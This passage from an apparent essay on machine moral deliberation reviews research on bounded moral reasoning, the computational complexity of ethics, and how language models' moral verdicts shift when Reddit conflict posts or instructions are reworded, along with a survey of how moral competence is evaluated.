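Here α and β are positive constants that scale how much of the budget the agent uses to represent the situation and to reason about it. The exponent p, which is at least 1, sets how quickly the amount used for reasoning grows with depth. If α, β and p are all 1 and the budget is 120, an agent with a breadth of 10 can look 11 steps ahead. With a breadth of 20 it can look 5 steps ahead, and with 40 only 2.

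*Moral regret* measures the effect of the limits as the long-run moral value of the best possible action minus that of the action the agent chose. Kanwal and colleagues illustrate it with a platform trying to reduce polarisation among two extremists, two moderates and one "connector". The platform can sanction only the extremists, or both the extremists and the connector. Sanctions cause resentment, which fades slowly. The numbers are the values the platform calculates for each policy, and those closer to zero are better.

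| Steps followed | Extremists only | Extremists and connector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A platform that looks two steps ahead also sanctions the connector, because it stops calculating before the backlash arrives. Its regret is the difference between the two values in the last row, about 0.32. Looking ten steps ahead removes the error. Too little breadth causes the same loss. If the platform treats the extremists and the connector as one group, it has to sanction all three or none, so it cannot choose the best policy however far it looks ahead.

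This depth is narrower than deep moral evaluation requires. Kanwal and colleagues first describe depth broadly, to include integrating perspectives and reasoning about principles, but their formal definition counts only steps of consequences. Their model also assumes that the agent already knows what is morally valuable and how actions affect it. A platform could follow consequences for any number of steps without considering whether polarisation is the right thing to measure, or whether someone should talk to the connector before sanctioning anyone.

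Within those limits, the model helps answer a question Yaacov raises about his design. He wants the system to expand its map as far as possible when a conflict is hard to resolve, and he asks how it should know when to stop. On Kanwal and colleagues' account, it should stop when adding another entry would take resources from reasoning that would reduce regret more. But the system cannot calculate its regret in the current case, because it would need to know the best answer. At most, it could use earlier cases to estimate how much extra deliberation usually helps.

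Kanwal and colleagues also interpret ethical theories as ways of allocating the budget. Utilitarians use it for breadth, and contractualists use it to follow consequences for a few people. Virtue ethics becomes a trained habit with no lookahead, much like Yaacov's fast model. Kanwal and colleagues call these sketches caricatures. If the sketches are even roughly right, some disagreement between theories comes from limited resources, whereas Yaacov attributes it to a real plurality of values.

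More computing power would allow more deliberation but wouldn't remove the problem. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, compares it to choosing the best salad when the taste of a combination doesn't follow from the taste of its ingredients. Thirty ingredients make 1,073,741,823 possible salads, and tasting one a second would take about 34 years. Each extra ingredient roughly doubles the number. The number of combinations can grow just as fast when moral reasons change one another, and Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This still allows for machines that settle for a good enough answer, as people do.

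### Do language models deliberate reliably?

Yaacov's system depends on language models at every step, so it needs models that read a case the same way when only the wording changes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested whether models do this, using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Another model rewrote each post in eleven ways that were meant to keep the conflict the same. Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites and agreed that all of them kept it the same.

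GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, and could also decline to give a verdict. The table shows how often a rewrite changed a model's verdict.

| Change to the post | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Minor edits, such as a different location | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
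| A different point of view, such as third-person narration | 24.3% |

The models gave a different judgment about 8% of the time when they judged the same text again, so the minor edits made no real difference, but changing the point of view clearly did. The persuasive remarks are harder to interpret because the opinions of other people who know the situation may be evidence.

The remarks didn't always help the narrator. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of tea with caffeine, which makes her anxious. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him.

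Changes to the instructions had larger effects. On 100 unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, the part of the input that sets a model's general behaviour, changed 22.5%. When the models received only the post and answered freely, 55% of verdicts differed. Part of that 55% may be sorting error, because another model assigned the free answers to categories, and two human annotators agreed on only 66% of a sample.

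The explanation-first result is the most relevant to Yaacov's proposal because the experiment compares reasoning before a verdict with reasoning after it. In the larger sample of posts, the models that explained first more often blamed everyone or no one. But the experiment cannot show which order gives better judgments, because these conflicts have no agreed answers.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tried four models built to reason at length, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini. When the instructions changed, these models' verdicts changed 19.4% of the time, not much less often than those of the ordinary models. Three of the four had visible reasoning. When one of these three rechecked its reasoning under all three sets of instructions, its verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never rechecked. The models tended to recheck the same cases, so the most likely explanation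 is that those cases were harder, not that rechecking does harm.

All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and the rates may be quite different for newer ones. The risk still matters for the design, because if a retelling can change a model's verdict, it can probably change the moral map too, and every later step starts from the map. A designer could have the system draw one map from Mrs Lindqvist's point of view and another from the night worker's, then examine the differences. If the system settled them by a vote instead, it would be aggregating before it had begun to deliberate.

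### Scoring the reasoning

Stable verdicts would not be enough to show that a system deliberates, since a machine that always blamed the narrator would also give them. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar presented at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, reviewed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one of the papers score the models' verdicts, and 75% compare the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as the opinions of crowdworkers.

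Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people often disagree about moral cases, and that different ways of aggregating their judgments give different reference answers. They would rather test whether a system's verdicts fall within a reasonable range, whether it can justify them, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are understandable. Their "reasonable range" resembles Yaacov's threshold, and someone has to set its limits too.

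The survey also shows how little evidence exists about the steps Yaacov adds. He needs a system that can pick out what matters in a situation and ask good questions. Snoswell and colleagues found only one paper that gives a model raw information instead of a case with the moral features already identified, and only three that test whether a model can tell that it needs to know more. About half the papers ask for justifications, and 39% assess the quality of the reasoning, but none checks whether the stated reasons produced the verdict.

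That gap is most serious for Yaacov, who wants people to be able to understand and evaluate a system's reasoning. If the written reasons did not influence the choice, an auditor could learn nothing from them about how the system will behave next time. Yaacov leaves open whether such reasoning can reliably shape behaviour.

Researchers could test both abilities without building the whole system. They could describe Mrs Lindqvist's case without mentioning the bakery, let the model ask questions, and count how often it finds out why she gets up at three. They could then take the reason the model calls decisive, change the facts so that it no longer applies, and see whether the recommendation changes.
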